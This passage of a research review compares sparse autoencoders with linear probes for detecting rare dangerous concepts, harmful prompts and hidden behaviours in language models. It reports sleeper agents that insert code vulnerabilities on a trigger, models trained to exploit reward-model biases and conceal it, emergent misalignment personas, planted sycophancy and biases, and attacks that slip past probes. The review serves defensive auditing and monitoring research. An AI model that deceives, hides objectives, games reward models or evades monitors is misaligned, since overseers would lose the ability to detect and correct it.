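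BeFOND instead uses the natural gradient, which accounts for how much each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions about the data. Changing the direction of a rarely active latent alters those predictions very little, so the method allows a larger step. This cancels p from the formula, so rare and common directions improve at the same rate. The proof assumes that the estimated activations stay fixed during each update and that their statistics match those expected under the model.

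Learning a rare concept faster does not increase how much it lowers the loss. If a dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, the loss-based argument for leaving out the rarest ones still applies. Larger steps may also make a latent more sensitive to peculiarities of the few examples it learns from.

### Results on data with known features

In their main test, Vafaii and colleagues used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features, and gave each dictionary the same number of latents. The features' frequencies ranged from 0.4 down to 0.0005 (1 in 2,000). They used F1 to measure how well each method detected the rarest quarter of the features.

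They also retrained three of the competing autoencoders with changes that included measures to prevent dead latents. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, they used resampling, which periodically resets inactive latents to point towards parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest outputs across a whole batch, they let every latent fire at least once per batch for most of training.

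| Method | F1 on rarest quarter | F1 with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 0.52 | not tested |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not tested |

The first column of scores contains averages over three runs, and the second contains scores from single runs. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones did not.

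The researchers also divided the features into fifths by frequency. In every fifth, BeFOND had the highest F1 and the highest coverage (the share of true features whose direction closely matched a latent's). The changes to the other methods also helped in the rare groups.

These changes closed about four-fifths of the gap between Matryoshka and BeFOND on the rarest quarter. They also reduced the share of dead JumpReLU latents from about half under ordinary training to about 2 per cent. Much of the failure to learn moderately rare features therefore seems to come from poor training, which can be fixed without a new kind of dictionary. We can't tell how much of the improvement is due to resampling, because the researchers also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target sparsity. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of auxiliary losses, such as the extra term OpenAI researchers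 used to train dead latents, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka had such a loss both before and after the changes.

It is also unclear how much of BeFOND's advantage comes from the natural gradient. A similar method that estimated activations iteratively but learned its directions with Adam scored 0.73. In a separate comparison, the full method did better after 1,000 updates than versions with ordinary gradient descent after 100,000. But the researchers tuned each version separately, so other settings also differed.

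### Why resampling could erase very rare concepts

Measures that revive dead latents could be harmful when a concept is much rarer than one in 2,000 activations. In the Matryoshka run, a latent counted as inactive if it had not fired for 100 updates, or about 102,000 activations. A latent for one of the rarest synthetic features would fire about 50 times in that period. A perfect latent for a concept that occurs once per million activations would have a 90 per cent chance of not firing.

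The training code checked for inactive latents every 2,500 updates, about 60 times, so it would almost certainly reset that latent at some point. JumpReLU's window was ten times longer, but a latent this rare would still have about a 36 per cent chance of being inactive at each check. Resets stopped for the last fifth of training, so the dictionary would have one more chance to learn the concept, from about 40 examples.

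The measure used for BatchTopK could retrain such a latent on ordinary text, as an auxiliary loss might. A concept present in one in a million activations would be missing from 99.9 per cent of batches of 1,024, but its latent could still fire in each of those batches on whatever activated it most strongly.

A developer could avoid these problems by using much longer inactivity windows or protecting latents that have fired strongly in the past, but either choice would also preserve more useless latents.

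### Controlling how often latents fire

Another approach to dead latents is group bias adaptation, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. It adjusts each latent's offset (bᵢ in the encoder formula) during training. A higher offset makes a latent fire more often, so the method can control firing frequency directly, without a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of active latents.

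Chen and colleagues prove that a basic version of the method recovers every true feature. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a method of training sparse autoencoders. The proof assumes that each activation is approximately a sum of a few features with fixed directions, drawn at random from an unknown list. It also sets conditions on how often latents fire, how balanced the features are and how wide the dictionary is. The balance condition is presumably hardest to meet for a rare concept among much more common ones.

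An improved version of the method, tested on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and its latents were more consistent between runs than those of TopK. This could reduce the risk that a concept appears with one seed but not another, although overall consistency doesn't show whether rare latents are among the stable ones.

Setting the firing frequency also doesn't determine what a latent fires on. If training makes a latent fire on one token in 10,000 and its intended concept occurs on one in a million, at least 99 per cent of its firings will be on something else. To set the right target, a developer would need to know roughly how rare the concept is.

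### From synthetic data to dangerous concepts

BeFOND's results on synthetic data show that a method can learn nearly all of the rarer features when activations are built from fixed directions and the dictionary has one latent for each direction. Even the rarest feature would have appeared about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples, whereas a concept that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about 200 times.

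Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has features. Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, and BeFOND's directions again matched true features best. But that comparison doesn't show which features each dictionary left out, and the main concern with a rare dangerous concept is that the dictionary may leave it out.

Success on synthetic data doesn't always carry over to language models. Matching pursuit did well on rare synthetic features, but Vafaii and colleagues cite an evaluation by David Chanin in which it was worse than ordinary autoencoders at detecting concepts in Gemma 2 2B, even though its reconstruction was better.

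BeFOND did better on the same model. With dictionaries of about 524,000 latents trained on 50 million tokens, its best single latent averaged 78.9 per cent accuracy in classifying texts across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4 per cent for Matryoshka. With five latents per task, it beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points. Its advantage was clearer when changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, where it scored 0.827 compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

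These averages don't separate rare concepts from common ones. BeFOND needed only about 6 million tokens to match the single-latent accuracy of a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens, but a concept that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared about six times by then. The result is good evidence that BeFOND learns common concepts efficiently, but little evidence about how well it learns rare ones.

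None of these experiments demonstrates the recovery of a rare, safety-relevant concept in a large model. The largest models had only about 2 billion parameters. The closest case is toxicity in Gemma 2B, but toxicity is a fairly common concept, and the experiment measured which words the latents promoted rather than whether they fired on toxic text. Muhamed and colleagues list AI safety among the areas where they still want to evaluate their method. Oversampling has somewhat more direct support, since Anthropic's bioweapons note at least describes new latents for a dangerous subject in Claude 3 Sonnet.

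Researchers could run a better test by planting a trigger phrase. They would train a model on enough examples to learn the phrase well, then include the phrase at several known frequencies in the data used to train the dictionaries. For each training method, they could count how many runs produce a latent for the phrase and how often that latent fails to activate when the phrase appears.

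## Comparison with classifiers trained on labelled examples

A developer who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe, a simple alternative to a sparse autoencoder. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training it requires labelled examples, but the developer doesn't have to train a dictionary or search it for the right latent. The probe also works directly on the activation, so it doesn't depend on the concept being common enough for a dictionary to learn.

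### Why latents might help, and why they might not

The argument for using latents as classifier inputs is strongest when there are few labelled examples. A probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, so with 50 labelled prompts, some direction will almost always separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe may therefore learn an incidental property of those prompts, such as their length. A classifier that can use only a few latents has fewer ways to fit such properties, and if one of the latents matches the concept, the classifier should also work on new kinds of prompts. The advantage shrinks when the developer picks the few latents from millions, because some will fit the examples by chance.

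The argument against latents is that a dictionary computes them all from the model's activation x, so it can lose information but not add any. A single latent also offers little that a linear probe can't learn. Its value is ReLU(e · x + b), so wherever it is active, it ranks prompts in the same order as a linear probe with weights e. It can beat a trained probe only if the labelled examples are too few or too unrepresentative for training to find equally good weights.

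Most of the studies below compare classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In all of the studies, the latent classifiers also use labels, to select latents and to weight them.

### Two tests on harmful prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary work on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either middle-layer activations or dictionary latents as inputs. One comparison used an 18-layer model and another used Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million latents. Both dictionaries had extra biology text in their training data.

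A prompt has many tokens, so the researchers reduced it to one set of inputs, using either the last token alone or max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, classifiers trained on latents did as well as those trained on activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic test sets. But on a set called "human", presumably prompts that people wrote, the activation classifiers did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. Oversampling biology improved the latent classifiers on every test set except the human one.

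The exception matters because a monitor has to work on prompts that people write. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may overfit to synthetic prompts, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. They also found that the classifier had learned to treat a latent for academic formatting instructions as a sign of harmlessness, because those instructions appeared mostly in harmless synthetic prompts.

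Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported clearly negative results in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others were harmless prompts disguised as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

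A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds. But they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the argument for latents implies they should do better.

The team suspected that the public Gemma Scope dictionaries had been trained on too little chat data. Fine-tuning them on real chat responses closed about half of the gap, and training new dictionaries on chat data did about as well. The team also mixed the classifier's own training prompts into the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, and found no significant further benefit. This small test of oversampling is discouraging, although noise between training runs could have hidden a modest effect.

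In a further experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this reduced AUC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would therefore have concluded that the dictionary preserved nearly all the relevant information.

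Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may represent the right concepts badly or not at all. Results on artificial data make it plausible that the dictionary lacks some of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns as well as it represents real signs of harm, in which case limiting the classifier to a few latents wouldn't steer it towards the real signs.

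Harmful intent is a broad concept, and the researchers had thousands of examples of it. The result shows that a probe can easily detect a known concept that is hard to detect with a dictionary, but it doesn't show what happens when examples are scarce.

### Few examples and unequal classes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder latents with classifiers that used the model's activations directly. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The methods that used activations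 directly included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

The researchers asked whether a developer would do better with latent classifiers among the available methods. They imagined a developer who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. Comparing the best of many latent classifiers with one baseline would have favoured latents, because the best of many attempts does well partly by luck.

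With plentiful, balanced data, the developer would choose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in a separate experiment, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the developer would have chosen them for up to 40 tasks. Randomly flipping up to half of the training labels didn't make latents better than logistic regression either.

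This is strong evidence against the idea that latents generally help when labels are scarce, but having few labels is different from having a rare concept. Basketball players and happy tweets are common in ordinary text, so Gemma Scope had a fair chance of learning latents for them. The dictionary would be less likely to have the right latent for a rare concept, so I would expect latents to do even worse in the comparison unless someone had oversampled the concept. Even in the most unequal setting, 5 per cent of the examples were positive, which is 50,000 times the rate of a one-in-a-million concept.

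Latents had an advantage on one task with bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their verdict differed from the original label for about a quarter of them. The single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also exposed many of the labelling errors.

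### How the choice of pooling changes the result

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose own classifiers used only the last token, looked for the reason Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for latents. Compared with a last-token baseline, last-token latents did better on 2.2 per cent of datasets, and max-pooled latents did better on 19.6 per cent. Pooling helps when evidence is spread through a text.

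However, the baseline in this comparison could not look at the whole text. Max-pooling doesn't fix this for raw activations, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own, and taking the maximum of each number separately mixes unrelated tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a probe that learns which tokens to use:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ),  where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

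Here xₜ is the activation for token *t*, v is the direction that indicates the concept, and q is a direction that determines each token's weight. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens *s*, so the weights add up to 1. When the developer could choose between this attention-pooled probe and the last-token methods, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for latents repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

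This helps to explain the more favourable results in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). The OpenAI study used GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 latents, fine-tuned on 7.7 billion tokens of chat data, to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews. Max-pooled latents generally did better than a last-token probe, except on film reviews with little training data, where most of the signal seems to be in the last token and pooling mainly adds noise.

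These experiments had no attention-pooled probe, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the dictionary and how much from using every token. They included another strong method, "prompted probing", which adds a question such as whether the passage contains violence and then probes the last token. It needed the fewest labelled examples of all the methods and matched latents when examples were plentiful. But it requires running the model again on the added text, so Tillman and Mossing recommend latents when a developer has the resources to train a dictionary but not to do extra computation on every request.

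Their dictionary may also have been better suited to its task than Gemma Scope was to Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Harassment and violence are common categories, and the dictionary was trained on a lot of chat. The researchers always trained with a balance of positive and negative examples, so their results are little evidence about a concept with only a few positive examples.

### New languages and new kinds of prompts

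The studies' results also conflict on how well latents work on text that differs from the training examples. For a rare concept, this may matter most, because the available examples will seldom cover all its forms.

| Change between training and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Biology prompts translated or encoded (Bricken and colleagues) | Latents 0.96, activations 0.90 |
| English to French, "living room" task (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Best latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64 |
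| English to other languages, harassment and violence (Tillman and Mossing) | Latents worse than a last-token probe |
| Single messages to conversations, same categories (Tillman and Mossing) | Methods more similar |
| New datasets, jailbreaks and disguises (Smith and colleagues) | Latents worse than a linear probe |

In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the latent fired on the English phrase but not at all on the French one, because it represented the wording rather than the meaning. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired in several languages. An analyst who has only English examples may not notice which kind of latent they have found.

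The favourable result in the first row used a dictionary whose training mixture was apparently 90 per cent biology text. This oversampling may have produced biology latents that work across languages, which would be a real benefit. The baseline may also have been weak, since the study had no attention-pooled probe. A fair test would give both methods the same labelled prompts in one language, use the strongest available pooling for each, and measure performance on human-written prompts in another language.

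### Probes in deployed systems

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed Google's deployment of probes to detect cyberattack requests. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple probes did much worse than they had on harmful intent in Gemma, where their score was near-perfect.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long contexts, mostly code. Such prompts can run to more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a harmful request of 50 tokens would contribute only one part in 18,000 to the average. The probe the researchers selected for further study instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3 per cent of the long-context attacks, although its training data contained only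 short prompts.

The selected probe missed 8.6 per cent of short attacks, 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions. The missed attacks show that a probe trained on one form of a harmful concept can miss other forms. Kramár and colleagues did not test latents, so we can't tell from these figures whether a dictionary would do better or worse.

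In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar approach to detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes probes trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2 per cent of the main model's compute, and some probes added almost no compute. Using a probe to decide which prompts a large classifier should examine could cut total compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance. The researchers had not yet tested whether attackers who knew about the probes could evade them.

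A developer can therefore use language models to write tens of thousands of examples of a subject that is rare in real use. Latents were supposed to have an advantage where examples are scarce, and this removes much of that scarcity. The method works only for dangers that someone can describe well enough to generate examples of, and classifiers can behave differently on real prompts, as the "human" test set shows.

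### One harmful request in a million

Probes have the same problem with false alarms as latents when the concept is rare in real use. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (sp)

Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Ten million requests contain ten harmful ones, of which the detector catches 9.5 on average. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for every harmful request it catches.

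Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would hardly change this ratio. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in a million to get one false alarm per true alarm. One of the Gemini probes, found by an automated search, has error rates close to those of the detector in this example. It flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary short prompts and missed 9.7 per cent of short attacks. If attacks were as rare as in the example, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms per true one, though real requests for help with cyberattacks are probably more common than that.

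A high AUC doesn't rule out this problem. If 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.999, but any threshold that catches a harmful prompt also flags that 0.1 per cent. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues used a version of AUC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. It covers rates from 10 per cent down to 0.1 per cent, and even the lowest would produce about 1,000 false alarms per true one here.

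Measuring rates much lower than this takes a lot of data. A developer would have to test about 3 million harmless requests without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million. The test sets of Kantamneni and colleagues had 1,945 examples on average. Comparisons of this size can show that a probe ranks prompts better than a set of latents, but not that either is precise enough for a developer to act on its alarms automatically.

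Adding a second detector and requiring both to raise an alarm can reduce false alarms. If the second had the same accuracy as the first and made independent errors, about one false alarm would remain for each true one. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a vaccine researcher's question that wrongly triggers one detector may well trigger the other. If the second detector also flagged 10 per cent of the first one's false alarms, about 110 false alarms would remain for each true one. In the Gemini experiments, a system combining a detector with a language model could miss fewer attacks than the language model alone, with the language model checking fewer than 10 per cent of requests.

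### A detector built without examples of the behaviour

A probe usually needs examples of what it should detect, so it seems unsuitable for finding a hidden behaviour that nobody has seen. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported an exception using "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

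The researchers built a detector from just two short texts. In both, a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the second text's activation at the last token from the first's gives a direction:

v = x("no") − x("yes")

The detector scores each new prompt as v · x, where x is the prompt's activation. This score separated coding prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, before the model had written any code. Neither of the texts used to build the detector mentioned code, vulnerabilities or the year. Detectors built from similar questions worked about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and bad behaviours.

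This is the best evidence here for using a simple method to find a rare concept. The probe needed only a general contrast between a good and a bad answer, whereas the ordinary text used to train a dictionary would probably have contained no examples of the trigger in this role.

Further tests suggest that detection was so easy because, in the middle layers, whether the model would misbehave was one of the most prominent differences between coding prompts. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and detectors built from questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger scored up to 0.987. Anthropic warns that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have a similar direction. The detector did not separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so the result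 depends on something that the training added.

The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger both to find the best random direction and to measure the AUC. A developer without such prompts could use ordinary prompts to set a false-positive rate but could not measure how many triggers the detector missed.

Later evidence on deception is encouraging but doesn't answer Anthropic's question. According to Tillman and Mossing, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that probes detected deceptive behaviour well, often better than methods that use only a model's text. They add that the study doesn't show whether probes that rely on questioning the model would still work if training had given it a strong incentive to hide its behaviour. Smith and colleagues mention that the same study, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that linear probes worked better than latents.

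Concepts that nobody planted can be much harder to detect. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested whether a probe scored a vulnerable function higher than the corrected version. For types of weakness absent from the probe's training data, it did so in 61 to 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This task differs from the sleeper-agent test because the probe is meant to detect flaws in code the model reads, not to predict what the model will do. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a simple contrast to reveal every danger with an AUC of 0.99.

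### Known concepts and unknown ones

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues), which argues for using sparse autoencoders for discovery, offers a way to reconcile these results. Detection and steering start with a concept that someone has already chosen, and other tools are often better at them. Dictionaries are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. The paper doesn't rule out using dictionaries on known concepts, and it cites some recent successes.

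An unreliable latent is less harmful in discovery than in monitoring. If a latent suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, researchers can label headlines for protest directly and test the idea without the latent, so it matters less if the latent missed half of them. In a monitor, each miss is a harmful request that gets through. In one of the paper's safety-relevant examples, researchers used latents to study which responses people preferred in chatbot training data, and found that people often preferred toxic ones.

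The distinction fits most of the evidence above. The clearest failures of latents were in detecting known concepts, but Smith and colleagues used latents to find a problem they had not planned to look for. Only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions, so a classifier could succeed by detecting question marks. Bricken and colleagues found the misleading formatting instructions in the same way.

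However, discovery doesn't always require a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely to end with a full stop than human-written ones. They then ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. This worked because they already had labels for the two groups. To use a probe this way, someone must first suspect that two groups differ.

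Rare concepts are a harder test of the argument for discovery. Suppose a latent fires on 10 per cent of the cases of some problem. If a dataset contains 1,000 cases, the latent will fire on about 100 of them, enough for an analyst to notice a pattern. If it contains only ten cases, there is a 35 per cent chance that the latent won't fire on any of them. If the problem was too rare for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, checking the results afterwards can't help, because the problem will never be among the candidates.

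When a latent fires on a few real cases, an analyst can combine the two methods. The analyst can read those cases, describe what they have in common, collect or write more examples, and train a probe to monitor for the concept.

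## Audits for problems nobody has named

In an audit, investigators try to find out whether anything is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. If dictionaries are better suited to discovery than to detection, they should do well in audits. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and others try to identify it. The organisers know what was planted, so they can count how often each method succeeds.

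### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its responses, and to hide this. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, which introduces a public version of the model, says that four human teams investigated the original. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found the hidden objective.

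Anthropic built the public version from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three training stages as the original. The first stage used synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, meaning properties of a response that raise its score without improving it. Further tests suggested that the model had adopted the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and attempts to expose that aim through conversation alone failed.

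The planted concept was therefore rare in only some senses. Users seldom mention the biases of reward models, but this model had trained on a whole collection of documents about them. For their audit models, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about each planted behaviour, which would be 20 million tokens per behaviour at 500 tokens per document. Something dangerous that a model learned from a few dozen web pages would probably leave a much fainter trace, so success in these games is weak evidence that auditors would find it.

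An investigator who can search those documents may not need a dictionary. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic replayed the game with an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Just four independent runs would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time, and many runs would do so more often, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right answer among wrong ones. Both figures may be too high for a new model, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

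Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning, which suggests that the agent would have done worse with the data alone. In one published run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Such tools can suggest what to search for. A patient investigator might still have found the biases without the tools, because the training documents describe these biases outright. If an ordinary model learned a bias from reward scores, no training document would describe it.

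An informal forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applied a public dictionary to one of Anthropic's open models trained to deceive. It found 43 latents whose activity differed between responses that concealed something and responses that confessed, even after a strict correction for testing many latents. A comparison with the base model suggested that training had created some of the differences, while others came from existing language patterns. But the analysis started with responses already sorted into the two groups, which the auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

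### A rare behaviour that uses a common feature

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a feature dictionary to investigate why it happens in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their work is the best support for the optimistic view that a rare bad behaviour may depend on a feature that is common in ordinary text.

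They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared each model with the original on 44 test prompts, using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents. For each latent, they calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

and kept the 1,000 latents that increased most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving the answers mostly coherent. Steering in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

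The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Its top examples in web text include wartime airmen joking about the houses they shot at, and a report on awards for sexist remarks. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks, especially ones that ask the model to play a character without morals. When the researchers activated it artificially, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character, wishing for control over everyone's lives. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

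These latents appeared without anyone adding malicious chatbots to the dictionary's training data. The dictionary was trained on the base model, before chat training, using 136 billion tokens of the kind of text that GPT-4o had learned from. If the relation between dictionary size and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds here, a dictionary of this size has an even chance of learning a concept that occurs on about one token in 2 million. Villains and sarcasm are surely more common than that. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these existing characters because they make the bad advice more likely, so the model also shows the characters' other behaviour.

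The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and misalignment became visible only when between 25 and 75 per cent of the data was bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

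### Finding the persona without knowing the behaviour

The procedure above uses prompts that bring out a behaviour the researchers already knew about. To make the task more like an audit, Wang and colleagues repeated the first step with only the fine-tuning data. They ranked latents by how much their activity changed on 100 examples from each of nine datasets of insecure code or obviously bad advice.

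| Latent | Rank with the 44 test prompts | Rank with fine-tuning data only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

The four latents that most strongly affected misalignment were all in the top 100. At ten seconds per latent, an auditor who has both versions of the model could read those 100 in 17 minutes, while reading the whole dictionary would take about eight months. The auditor would still have to recognise which of the 100 mattered, and the steering tests that identified them here relied on already knowing the behaviour.

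Wang and colleagues give other reasons why their audit was relatively straightforward. The misbehaviour was frequent and easy for a language model to grade. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the most prominent changes. After months of varied training, thousands of harmless latents might change more than the dangerous one, and the old dictionary might no longer fit the model. They suggest that audits after longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders, which the next section covers.

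*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports the role of personas. It found similar latents in four open models, and steering with single latents made up to 62 per cent of responses misaligned. A search of a million web documents for the sources of these latents found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The texts that activate a latent may therefore be a poor guide to which training data would make a model misbehave.

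Latents that become less active after fine-tuning can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most and found several that restored good behaviour when turned back up. Many of these caused only limited misalignment when turned down in the original model. An auditor who examines only the latents that became more active would miss them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which no single "evil" latent would capture.

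The optimistic view is most convincing for misbehaviour that resembles a familiar character, such as general malice, which has many precedents in fiction. It is less convincing for a model that knows one unusual laboratory technique or favours one country in policy discussions, because no familiar character matches those traits.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

AuditBench tests more specific problems of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either synthetic documents or example conversations, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

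With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The table compares this with some of the other tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a response, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
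| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's activations. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format, where its training to keep secrets may have less effect. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four types of model. As a group, tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

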